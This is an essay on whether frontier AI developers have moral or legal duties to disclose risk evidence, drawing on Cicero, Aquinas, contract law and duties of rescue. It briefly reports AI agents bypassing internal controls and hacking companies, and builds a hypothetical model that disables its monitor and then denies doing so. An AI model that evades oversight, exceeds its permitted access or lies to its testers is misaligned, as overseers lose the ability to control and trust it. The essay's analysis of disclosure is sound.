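# Why AI Developers Might Owe Others What They Know About Risk: Superior Knowledge as a Ground of Disclosure Duties

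## What AI developers know that others do not

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Writers on AI policy call them frontier developers. These companies test new models for dangerous abilities before anyone outside can use them, keep records of what goes wrong, and run models internally that the public has never seen. They therefore have evidence about the dangers of AI that governments, researchers and ordinary people lack. Whether they owe any of this evidence to others, how much, and to whom is both a moral and a legal question. Older fields already have disclosure duties. A surgeon tells the patient about the risks of an operation, a drug company reports side effects to a regulator, and in many places the seller of a house has to disclose damp. These duties don't all have the same justification,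 and it is not obvious which justifications, if any, apply to a company whose product might harm people who have never bought it.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer networks or its tendency to mislead the people who supervise it. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. An epistemic asymmetry exists when one party knows, or can find out, much more about a matter than another party whom it affects. The definition includes what a party can find out because otherwise a developer could shrink the asymmetry by not running tests.

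In moral philosophy, the ground of a duty is what makes the duty exist and determines its content and limits. If Ana must return a book to Ben on Friday because she promised to, her promise is the ground. It explains why she owes him that book on that day and why he can release her from the duty. Hers is also a directed duty, meaning that she owes it to a particular party, whom she would wrong by breaking it. Ben has a claim right, an entitlement that consists in Ana's duty to him. Some duties are not owed to anyone in particular. On many views, people ought to give something to charity, but no particular charity is wronged when the money goes to another. If a developer's duty to disclose is like Ana's, some people are entitled to demand the information, but if it is like the duty to give, silence may be wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

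### Evidence that only the developer holds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, lists information asymmetries among the four main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what went into the training data, which safety problems came up during development, and how each model did on internal evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They keep much of this private.

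Training data bears directly on a model's hazards. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so an outsider who does not know what the data included has a harder time judging what the model might be able to do. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep the data secret, including intellectual property, competition and the security of the model. Bengio and colleagues add that this secrecy can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

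It is nearly impossible for outsiders to check an AI developer's results by repeating the experiment, as they could in many sciences. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and nobody can test a model without access to it. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model it has not released, can therefore reveal a hazard that no outsider could notice.

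Incidents are a partial exception, because some leave evidence outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI said that autonomous AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, recounts both events and notes that outside researchers have since identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents. The victim of such an intrusion has its own logs, but only the developer has a record of misbehaviour that stays inside its test environment.

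Developers publish some of what they know, when they choose to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "previously unreported data from within Anthropic" to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development. According to this data, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Readers learn something from such figures, but they cannot know what the unpublished data would add.

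### Private evidence and better judgement

An AI developer holds private evidence, including training data, test results, incident records and the behaviour of unreleased models. "Superior knowledge" can also mean better judgement about what the facts mean, and someone can have private evidence without better judgement, or the reverse. A radiologist and a patient may look at the same X-ray, and only the radiologist sees the fracture. A landlord who alone has inspected the boiler may not know whether the knocking is dangerous. The difference matters for disclosure because a company can hand over evidence for others to weigh, but they must either trust its judgement or acquire the skill themselves.

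Hardly anyone disputes that developers have private evidence, but there is dispute about whether they are better judges of the overall risk. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for caution: developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge in a new model, nobody can reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Developers have the test results, but they rely on the same immature science of risk assessment as everyone else.

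In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), an outside critic, credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but thinks it still inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good if its approaches can handle the problems, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond them. Mowshowitz also discusses questions from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about the methodology of Anthropic's risk report. Access to the company's files would not by itself settle a disagreement about how hard the whole problem is, because that disagreement does not depend on any one secret test result.

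Some of the most detailed figures on how differently insiders and outsiders see AI come from Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of the company's staff and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Their questions included when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also fed each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth rate the answers implied.

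| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (those in work) | 75% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of the work they do now | 5% (those in work) | over half |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
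| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The samples differ in ways that affect the comparison, as Park details in a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The adults came from an online panel that people join by choice, and the pollster weighted their answers to match the population. The staff answered an unweighted internal poll, open to all departments. Between 12% and 21% of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. In a repeat poll of 7,613 adults in September, the public figure for a Nobel-level discovery was 44%, the largest change on any question.

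The gap between 39% and 91% is a poor measure of what the staff know and the public does not. The questions covered capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and re-employment, but not the chance of a catastrophe, and somebody who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may think the danger large or small. Some of the gap may come from private evidence, if staff have seen unreleased models, but staff also use AI far more than the public does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. People who expect AI to advance quickly are also presumably more inclined to take a job at an AI company.

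Two of the survey's findings favour experience over secrets as the explanation. Staff and public largely agreed on what AI can do now, which would be a little surprising if staff were drawing on knowledge of much stronger hidden systems. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength in both groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ more in their experience of AI's capabilities than in their theory of the labour market.

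A similar gap exists beyond one company's employees. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center polled 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and surveyed experts separately. The two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions, but both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. Zhou (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that we do not yet know who is right about 2030.

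The surveys give good evidence that people close to the technology expect much more of it than the public does, but almost no evidence that these people are better judges of its dangers. An argument for disclosure is therefore stronger if it starts from private evidence than if it depends on developers being wiser than their critics.

### When a company knows something

A poll of employees is also a poor guide to what a company knows. The staff at Anthropic answered for themselves, and their answers are not the company's forecasts, even where 91% of employees agree. However, a company may well know what is in a test log that only one engineer has read.

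A workable criterion is that a company knows a fact if the fact is in its records or an employee has learned it on the job, and if the people who decide for the company either know it or would know it if internal reporting worked as it should. By this criterion, a company can know more than any one employee does. For example, one team may have the log of a model switching off a monitor, while another team knows that the same monitor guards the internal network. The company also cannot plead ignorance because its chief executive never opened the memo that reported a fact. The criterion is harder to apply to judgements. When the staff's estimates of a risk diverge, the company may have no single estimate, but it has a record that its staff disagree, and that record is evidence that outsiders lack.

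### The gap in US law

In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found that US law had not settled what a company must do with an alarming test result. No broad legal requirement obliges AI developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour, new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm.

General laws do cover some kinds of incident. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain types of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by concealing known weaknesses. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they assess certain catastrophic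 risks. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing "may have no clear obligation" to make it public if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific reporting rule. Bills in Congress would narrow this gap, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### An example case

Suppose that a frontier developer has trained a new model but not released it. Its staff give the model 1,000 long tasks in a test environment they designed to elicit misbehaviour. In 12 of the tasks, the model switches off the software that monitors it, then denies it when the testers ask. Nobody is harmed. When the staff discuss the result, their estimates of the chance that this line of models will lead to a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 2%. No law clearly requires the company to publish the test results or the estimates.

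The case is hypothetical, and its figures include both evidence and judgement. The count of 12 in 1,000 is private evidence that anyone with the logs could check. Allowing for chance variation, the underlying rate in tests like these is probably between 0.6% and 2.1%. The rate in ordinary use could differ, because nobody there is trying to provoke the behaviour, and because a model that can recognise a test might behave worse outside it. The estimates from 0.1% to 2% are judgements. The highest is twenty times the lowest, they are not based on a count of past catastrophes, and a competent outsider with the same logs might arrive at a figure outside that range. A company could disclose either the count or the estimates without the other.

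Four parties might want to hear about it. The first is a user, such as a bookkeeper who works every day with an earlier model from the same line. She could stop using it, or keep her clients' accounts away from it, if she knew of a reason to. The second is a farmer who has never used an AI system. He has no dealings with the company and no product to give up, but a catastrophe would still affect him. The third is a regulator, whose office may be able to demand documents or delay a release if someone there knows there is something to ask about. The fourth is an outside evaluator, an organisation with the skill to read the 12 transcripts and judge whether the staff's range is reasonable. It cannot compel anyone, and it sees only what the developer agrees to show it.

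## Whether knowing more is enough to create a duty to tell

The simplest argument for disclosure concerns any party A and any party B. It has three premises:

1. A knows of a danger to B.
2. B does not know of it.
3. A can tell B at little cost.

The conclusion that A must tell B does not follow from the three premises alone, because they describe facts and the conclusion is about what A ought to do. The argument needs a fourth premise, that anyone who can easily tell another person about a danger unknown to that person must do so. With this premise added, it is the bare-asymmetry argument, which relies on the difference in knowledge and does not depend on how A and B are related or where the danger came from.

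Easy cases make the fourth premise attractive, but they involve more than superior knowledge. A walker who knows that a bridge is rotten should shout if a stranger is about to step onto it, but the stranger is also likely to die and nobody else is there to help. Suppose instead that a nutritionist in a supermarket queue sees the man in front of her buying a week's worth of very salty ready meals. She knows of a danger to him that he may not know about, and she could tell him in one sentence. Few people would think that she wrongs him by keeping quiet. His doctor, who knows the same thing about salt, probably does have a duty to mention it. The nutritionist and the doctor have the same advantage in knowledge over him, so something else must explain the difference.

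### The grain merchant at Rhodes

Cicero posed a similar problem in *De Officiis* ("On Duties"), a work on ethics from about 44 BC. Rhodes is in famine, and grain is selling at enormous prices. An honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with a large cargo of grain, having passed other grain ships bound for Rhodes on the way. He can tell the Rhodians that more grain is coming, or say nothing and sell at the famine price.

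Two Stoic philosophers disagree about what the grain merchant should do. Antipater thinks a seller should disclose every detail he knows, because people are born into a fellowship and each person's interest ought to be the interest of the community. The merchant therefore must not hide from hungry people that food is near. Diogenes of Babylonia, Antipater's teacher, thinks a seller must disclose the defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. Diogenes has the merchant argue that he wrongs no one, since he has offered his grain openly and charges no more than his competitors.

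Diogenes adds that concealing something is different from not revealing it. He is not concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater just because he isn't revealing it at that moment, although knowing it would be worth more than knowing the price of wheat. Antipater appeals again to the bonds between human beings. Diogenes replies that if those bonds went so far, there would be no private property, and people would have to give their goods away instead of selling them.

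The example of the gods shows that a fact's usefulness to someone does not create a duty to tell them. It is a weaker objection to the bare-asymmetry argument, which is only about dangers. The merchant's secret is good news, and if the Rhodians don't hear it, they risk paying too much, though in a famine that could mean selling a farm for a few sacks of grain.

Cicero's second case involves real danger. A man sells a house that has a good reputation, but only he knows that it is unsanitary, has vermin in every bedroom and may collapse because its timber is unsound. Antipater thinks the seller's silence is worse than refusing to show a traveller the way, because the seller deliberately leads the buyer astray. Diogenes answers that nobody forced the buyer to buy, that he could use his own judgement, and that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to announce an unsanitary house for sale.

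Cicero decides against both sellers. He agrees with Diogenes that merely keeping quiet is not concealment. By his definition, people conceal something when they try, for their own profit, to keep it from others who have an interest in knowing it. The merchant therefore does wrong partly because of his reason for keeping quiet. A passenger on his ship who saw the grain fleet but had nothing to sell would have the same superior knowledge, but would conceal nothing by this definition.

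The merchant's profit also makes the third premise ambiguous. Telling the Rhodians would take no effort but cost him a great deal of money. If lost profit counts as a cost, he cannot tell them cheaply, and the bare-asymmetry argument does not apply to him. If it does not count, because he could make it only from their ignorance, the argument depends on a view about which gains he is entitled to. Cicero plainly thinks he is not entitled to this one. The same question arises for a frontier developer that expects a bad test result to lose it customers.

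### Hidden defects and future prices

Some thirteen centuries later, Aquinas judged the merchant less harshly in *Summa Theologiae*. He held that it is always wrong to give anyone an occasion of danger or loss, but that people have to give helpful advice only in certain cases, for instance when the other person is under their care or when nobody else can help. Someone who sells a tottering house or poisonous food gives the buyer an occasion of danger, so he must disclose the hidden defect and owes compensation if he does not. In reply to Diogenes' example of the auctioneer, Aquinas said that the seller need not announce the defects publicly, because that would frighten buyers away before they heard about the good qualities, but that he has to tell each person who offers to buy.

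On this view, the grain merchant does no injustice by selling at the current price, which will fall only when the other merchants arrive. It would be very virtuous of him to tell the Rhodians that more grain is coming, or to charge less, but he owes them neither.

*Pre-contractual duties to inform in Early Modern Scholasticism* (Decock and Hallebeek, 2010) describes a centuries-long dispute over whether a seller who knows the price will soon fall must tell the buyer. The jurist Bartolus held that a seller must tell if he knows from inside the administration that a decree will lower the official price. The theologian Gabriel Biel excused a grain merchant who kept quiet about other ships on their way, because the future is uncertain and the ships might never arrive. Konrad Summenhart thought that the coming supply already affected what the grain was worth, so if the price was 10 today and would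 soon be 8, the merchant could ask 9. The scholastics of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries concluded that the merchant had no duty to tell, because his knowledge was about the market and not about a defect in the grain.

A model that switches off its monitor has a defect in this sense, so a developer who knows about it resembles the seller of the house more than the merchant. Biel's excuse does not help the developer much either, because although the estimates of catastrophic risk in the example case are uncertain, the 12 incidents have already happened. But the farmer is not buying anything, so the part of Aquinas's view that could cover him is the principle against giving *anyone* an occasion of danger. That principle is about creating dangers, regardless of who knows more.

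### Information that costs money to find

An American case from the early nineteenth century, *Laidlaw v. Organ*, resembles the merchant's. A tobacco buyer knew that a peace treaty had just ended the War of 1812 and the naval blockade that had kept the price down. The seller did not know, and the US Supreme Court held that the buyer had no duty to tell him. Wonnell (1991), in *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure*, compares this with a case in which the seller of a house had to disclose that it stood on filled ground, which had caused structural problems. Courts are generally stricter with sellers than with buyers, and stricter about facts about the thing sold than about the market. They also consider whether someone got the information by chance, by effort or by breaking the law.

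Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, considers a party to a contract who knows that the other is mistaken about some fact. Whether that party must speak up depends, for Kronman, on whether they acquired the knowledge deliberately or casually. A company that pays geologists to survey land acquires its knowledge deliberately, while someone who overhears a useful remark on a bus acquires it casually. If the company had to share the survey before buying the land, the owner would raise the price, the company would gain little from its spending, and fewer companies would pay for surveys. The law therefore has a reason to let the company keep quiet. The bus passenger would have overheard the remark even with a duty to share it, so such a duty would not reduce the supply of information.

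Safety tests are deliberate and expensive. If Kronman's distinction applied directly, the developer in the example case would have a better claim to silence than one whose engineer had noticed the same behaviour by accident. The incentive argument also applies to ordinary products. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) discuss the concern that disclosure requirements, and liability for failing to disclose, reduce firms' incentive to investigate their products' risks. A company that has to publish every bad result can get fewer of them by running fewer tests.

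Whether this is a good reason to protect test results depends on what the information is for. *Mistake in Contract* combines Kronman's distinction with another, between productive information, which people can use to create value, and redistributive information, which only moves wealth from one party to the other. On the combined view, the law should protect productive information that someone has worked to find, but require people to disclose redistributive information even if they worked to find it. A test result that reveals a hazard is productive because people can use it to prevent harm, which seems to favor protecting it. However, its usefulness depends partly on what other people would do with it, whereas the company with the survey can use its information by buying the land and digging. A developer can repair its model without telling anyone about the hazard, but it has to tell other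 people something to get the bookkeeper to remove her clients' accounts or a regulator to delay a release.

Economic models do not settle the question. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need to be free to keep silent if they are to look for useful information. This favours disclosure by developers, who are sellers. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure does not give the best outcome if the seller already knows more than the buyer before investigating, as developers usually do. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm from its product even if it was not at fault. That result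 offers little reassurance about catastrophic risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

The worry about incentives is therefore serious. The natural remedy is to require certain tests as well as disclosure of the results, so that a company cannot avoid the duty by not looking for risks. This is imperfect because the developer often knows best which risks to test for.

A more basic reply to Kronman is that strangers exposed to a hazard are not bargaining partners. The tobacco seller could have refused the offer, asked about the news or waited a week, and he lost a better price. The farmer has no offer to refuse, and nobody pays him to bear the risk. A rule that lets traders profit from their research may benefit all of them over time, since each will sometimes be the one who knows more, but the farmer will never be the one with the test logs. So the developer cannot defend its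 silence towards him as fair dealing, even if forced disclosure would lead to less testing. But this reply also removes an argument for disclosure, because the duties that sellers owe to buyers do not extend to someone who is not a bargaining partner.

### Sellers who know more than their customers

One duty in business ethics does seem to rest on superior knowledge. In *Paternalism in the Marketplace* (1988), Ebejer and Morden proposed that salespeople should practise "limited paternalism". A limited paternalist explains the consequences of a decision and lets the customer make it, whereas a full paternalist would decide for them, for their own good. Under limited paternalism, customers lose only "the freedom to be ignorant".

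In their main example, a woman with a noisy car asks a mechanic for a new muffler and exhaust pipes, which cost $90. The mechanic sees that a $20 tail pipe would solve the problem. He should tell her this and let her choose. It would be wrong to silently take the $90, and also wrong to refuse the job, because she may have her own reasons for wanting a new exhaust system. By contrast, a salesperson selling an amplifier for $400 need not mention that the shop across the street sells it for $350, even if the customer asks whether there is anything else he should know. The duty covers only what a non-expert could not be expected to know, and anyone can check a price.

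Brockway, in *Limited Paternalism and the Salesperson*, accepts a duty to disclose but denies that it comes from superior knowledge. A salesperson does not have to tell a visitor about the shop across the street, even if the visitor has too little time in a strange town to check prices easily. A customer may also know more about a hi-fi or an investment than the salesperson and still depend on them, perhaps because only someone with a licence can make the sale. For Brockway, the duty comes from a general obligation not to harm people and to prevent harm when one reasonably can. The customer's dependence and trust determine whom the salesperson must protect and from what, and superior knowledge is only one reason people come to depend on each other.

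This explains the difference between the doctor and the nutritionist better than superior knowledge does. But Brockway's general obligation includes preventing harm to anyone we meet. That is close to the fourth premise of the bare-asymmetry argument and needs its own defence.

Walters, in *Limited Paternalism and the Pontius Pilate Plight*, objects that telling the customer is not enough. Jane owns a convenience store and believes it is wrong to help people harm themselves. According to limited paternalism, she can sell cigarettes without blame if she first explains the medical risks and her moral objections. Walters finds it odd that a warning could make her innocent of something she herself thinks wrong. The same objection would apply to a developer that published its 12 incidents and then released the model, if the people in charge believed releasing it was wrong.

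*Deception and Withholding Information in Sales* (2001) proposes a shorter list of duties. Salespeople should warn customers of potential hazards, avoid lies and deception, answer questions fully and honestly, and not steer customers towards purchases that they have reason to think will harm them. Other considerations can outweigh these duties. A shopkeeper does not have to warn people about the dangers of guns or tobacco, because almost everyone understands them. But someone who sells a car with anti-lock brakes should explain that drivers must not pump them in an emergency. Many people have heard that AI could be dangerous, but they would not know from this that a particular model switches off its monitor.

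### Shallow water

A Minnesota case largely isolates superior knowledge from the other considerations. In August 1986 Theodor Herman, 64, who had spent hundreds of hours boating on Lake Minnetonka, took four guests out on his boat. Another guest had invited one of them, 20-year-old Jeffrey Harper, whom Herman had never met. Herman anchored near an island where he knew the water stayed shallow a long way out. Nobody could see the bottom from the boat. While Herman was lowering the ladder, Harper asked Herman whether he was going in. Herman said yes, and Harper dived without warning into two or three feet of water. He broke his neck and became quadriplegic.

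Harper sued and lost in the state's supreme court. Justice Page (1993) wrote in *Harper v. Herman* that superior knowledge of a dangerous condition "by itself" does not make someone liable in negligence without a duty to protect. Such a duty generally requires a special relationship, such as that between an innkeeper and a guest. Nothing in the record showed that Harper was particularly vulnerable, unable to protect himself, or expecting Herman to protect him. Nor was there evidence that Herman held considerable power over Harper's welfare or gained financially from the trip. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a county knew about overcrowding at a day-care centre where children were abused. Those children had little opportunity to protect themselves and looked to the county for protection.

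The court was deciding whether Herman was liable, and people can behave badly without being liable. Many people would think he should have said "it's shallow here" when he dropped the anchor. But suppose a second boater, moored nearby, knew the lake just as well and saw Harper climb onto the side of Herman's boat. Most people would probably criticise this boater less than Herman, who was in charge of the boat and had chosen the spot. Both boaters knew the same thing, so their knowledge cannot explain why Herman seems more to blame.

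A developer's position differs from Herman's on most of the points the court listed. It has considerable power over other people's welfare, it expects to make money from its models, and the farmer cannot protect himself from them. It is less clear whether he expects the company to protect him.

### What has to be added

These cases suggest five conditions that might give someone who knows more a duty to tell: the stakes are high, the other party cannot find out, the other party depends on the one who knows, telling would be little burden, and the one who knows helped cause the danger.

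| | Grain merchant | House seller | Boat owner | Developer in the example case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Overpaying in a famine | Illness, or a collapsing house | Death or paralysis | A small chance of catastrophe |
| Inability to find out | Until the ships arrive | Nearly complete, as the defects are hidden | Slight, as a guest could ask or test the depth | Nearly complete |
| Dependence | Buyers need grain, but there are other sellers | The buyer relies on the seller for the facts | None, according to the court | Strong for users, disputable for strangers |
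| Low cost of telling | Only if lost profit does not count | Only if the lost part of the price does not count | Yes | Yes for the count of 12, less clearly for the transcripts |
| Causal role in the danger | None in the famine | Puts the buyer in the house | Chose the spot, but did not make it shallow | Made the model |

The stakes in the example case are high even on the lowest estimate. If a catastrophe killed a million people, a 0.1% chance of one would mean 1,000 expected deaths, and a 2% chance would mean 20,000. But a duty to tell depends on how much harm telling would prevent. If disclosure reduced the risk by a tenth, it would prevent between 100 and 2,000 expected deaths. If nobody could act on the information, disclosure would prevent none.

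Outsiders have almost no way to find out about the 12 incidents. *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* reviews a theory by the legal scholar Scheppele that takes into account both this difficulty and the stakes. Scheppele considers which rules rational people would choose in advance, without knowing their own narrow interests in a particular case. They would protect everyone against catastrophic losses caused by secrets. They would also require disclosure of "deep" secrets, whose existence the other party does not suspect, and of shallower ones when the parties have unequal chances of discovering them. The bookkeeper and the farmer may suspect that AI companies keep bad results private, but neither could discover the 12 incidents.

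Dependence varies more between the parties. The bookkeeper relies on the company, which has accepted her as a customer, so she fits Brockway's account well. The farmer has never trusted the company with anything. He depends on it only in that its decisions affect his safety and he can do nothing about them. Whether this kind of dependence can ground a duty is a question about trusteeship.

Reporting the count of 12 would take the developer very little effort. The developer might lose customers by reporting it, but Cicero would not accept that as an excuse. Publishing the full transcripts could do more harm, since they might reveal trade secrets or help someone defeat a monitor. A company can therefore satisfy this condition for one piece of information and not for another.

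The developer's causal role is clearer than in any of the other cases because it made the model. The danger also depends on what the developer does next. If it deleted the model and abandoned that whole line of development, it would have much less to warn anyone about.

Higher stakes, greater difficulty in finding out and a lighter burden of telling make a duty to tell stronger, but these three conditions could hold equally for anyone who happened to know. The other two, dependence and a causal role, connect the danger to one party. If a student with no ties to the company found the test logs on a lost laptop, she would have neither connection. The remaining case for telling would be that she could help to prevent a catastrophe with little sacrifice.

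## Warning as rescue, and warning about a danger one has made

If the student who found the test logs on a lost laptop ought to tell someone, the most likely reason is the same reason a passer-by ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Philosophers call this a duty of rescue. A developer may have this duty too, but it also made the model, and people who create a danger seem to owe more than people who come across one.

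### Principles of rescue

The pond comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). A man walking past sees a child drowning in shallow water and can save the child by wading in, though he will muddy his clothes. Singer thinks he must, because we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". Singer adds that it makes no difference how far away the victim is, or whether millions of other people could help just as well, in a passage quoted at length in Bauhn's *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* (2011).

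T. M. Scanlon defends a narrower principle than Singer's, on different grounds. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon thinks one such principle is Rescue, which requires us to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when we can do so with a "slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Gilabert (2007), in *Contractualism and Poverty Relief*, explains one way in which Rescue is less demanding than Singer's principle. Scanlon takes account of what people have already given, so small sacrifices cannot add up to an unlimited one, whereas Singer's principle seems to apply again after every gift until the giver is nearly destitute.

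A second principle of Scanlon's, Helpfulness, covers people who are not in desperate need. In chapter 5 of the book, a plane passenger talks to the woman in the next seat and realises he has information that would save her much time and effort in her life's main project. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to keep it from her out of mere indifference, since telling her would involve no significant sacrifice. This comes close to a duty to tell that rests on knowing more. But the principle applies only where helping is very easy, and the passenger already knows what his neighbour is trying to do, whereas the nutritionist in the supermarket queue doesn't know whether the man with the salty meals wants to hear about his blood pressure from a stranger.

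The student has a stronger reason to speak than the passenger, because Rescue applies to her as well. Sending the logs to a regulator would take her a few minutes. Neither principle requires her to have any tie to the company or to the people in danger.

### What a warning may cost

Many bioethicists accept only a duty of easy rescue, which applies when helping involves no significant risk or sacrifice. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) questions this limit with two examples. In the first, a man can save a child caught on a railway line by pushing his expensive sports car into the path of the train, and many people would say that he must. The second is the duty to warn in medicine. Clinicians sometimes have to tell relatives about a patient's infection or inherited risk, and psychiatrists have to warn people about a dangerous patient, even though a doctor who breaks confidentiality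 may face legal action.

The psychiatrists' duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who finds, or by professional standards should have found, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court based this duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient. A stranger who overheard the threat on a bus would probably have had no such legal duty, so the case is weaker evidence for a general duty to rescue than it first appears.

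The Tarasoff case is better evidence about developers' duties. Tarasoff had no dealings with the psychologist, just as the farmer has none with the company. The psychologist's duty came from his professional relationship with the patient who posed the danger. A developer has a closer link to its model, which it can switch off.

Bauhn proposes that nobody has to risk death, or the total and permanent loss of a capacity such as sight or the use of their limbs, to save a stranger, but that limited and temporary losses are no excuse for failing to help. An opera singer may not let a man drown just because she might catch a cold and be unable to perform for a while. A developer that loses customers after a warning is more like the opera singer than like someone who would be paralysed, because the people behind the company lose income but keep their capacity to act. Even bankruptcy, which is permanent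 for the company, would be a temporary setback for most of its staff.

Suppose that publishing the count of 12 in 1,000 would cost the developer $50 million in lost contracts. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and the warning cut the risk by a tenth, each expected death prevented would cost between $25,000 and $500,000. US agencies commonly value each death prevented at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. But the result depends heavily on how much the warning reduces the risk. If it cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth, each expected death prevented would cost between $25 million and $500 million, and the money would save more lives elsewhere.

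Besides costs to the helper, such as lost contracts, *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* counts costs to the recipient and to ideals, and any of these can be high enough that there is no duty to help. The bookkeeper might spend a week moving her clients' accounts after a warning about behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it. A company might also argue that a warning would delay a model that will help cure diseases. Singer has to take this argument seriously, since his principle is about preventing bad things whoever suffers them. But outsiders could not check the argument without the evidence that the company wants to withhold.

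### Strangers, small chances and other rescuers

Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, denies that Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond supports a principle as broad as Singer's. Suppose the passer-by is hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. Miller thinks he must still save the child, even if more people die as a result. The child has a right to his help, and other people may enforce it. For example, someone on a beach who cannot swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he helps a drowning bather.

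For Miller, this right normally arises from a direct encounter. When a victim and a rescuer are close together, the victim usually depends on that one rescuer, they recognise each other as people, and the rescuer has some responsibility for the space the victim is in. Miller allows for exceptions at a distance. The operator of the only drone in an area, for example, might have a duty to help someone they see in peril through its camera.

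The farmer's position is partly like that of the person on the drone operator's screen. Only the company has the logs, so he is vulnerable to its decision in a way that a famine victim is not vulnerable to any single donor. But he and the company never meet, and it has no particular person in mind. Rulli and Millum give a reason to discount this difference. They discuss Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who died in 1987 after Oregon's Medicaid programme denied him a bone marrow transplant. Television coverage caused widespread outrage. Rulli and Millum think that people favour victims like Coby because their need is more noticeable, and that this is no moral reason to put them first.

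Miller also wants to keep the duty narrow because a duty to help everyone in danger could take over a person's life, whereas a duty to rescue someone drowning nearby would rarely arise. This concern hardly applies to a frontier developer. Few organisations hold unpublished evidence of a catastrophic risk, and one that reported all of it would still have most of its time and money for other things. A developer's distance from the people at risk is therefore, by itself, a weak excuse for not warning them.

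Uncertainty is harder to deal with. Rulli and Millum describe rescue as averting "near-certain, serious harm", and the child in the pond will drown if nobody helps. The staff, however, estimate only a 0.1% to 2% chance that this line of models leads to catastrophe. A lifeguard who sees a shape with a one-in-fifty chance of being a swimmer in trouble should at least look through her binoculars. If she swam out to every one-in-a-thousand shape, she would be exhausted when somebody needed her. A duty to warn can still hold when the chance of harm is this small, because warning people often takes little effort and they can investigate before doing anything burdensome.

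Small chances spread over many people cause a further problem for Scanlon. As Gilabert explains, people can reject a principle only for reasons they have as individuals, so small burdens on many people do not simply add up. If a catastrophe would kill a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of one gives the farmer about a 1 in 8 million chance of dying from it, and a 2% chance gives him about 1 in 400,000. Unlike Singer, Scanlon cannot add up everyone's chances, so the farmer's complaint may be too weak to outweigh the lost contracts if it has to be discounted by his own chance of dying. Contractualists disagree about whether to discount complaints this way. The problem largely disappears if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because the farmer's own chance of dying is then between 0.1% and 2%.

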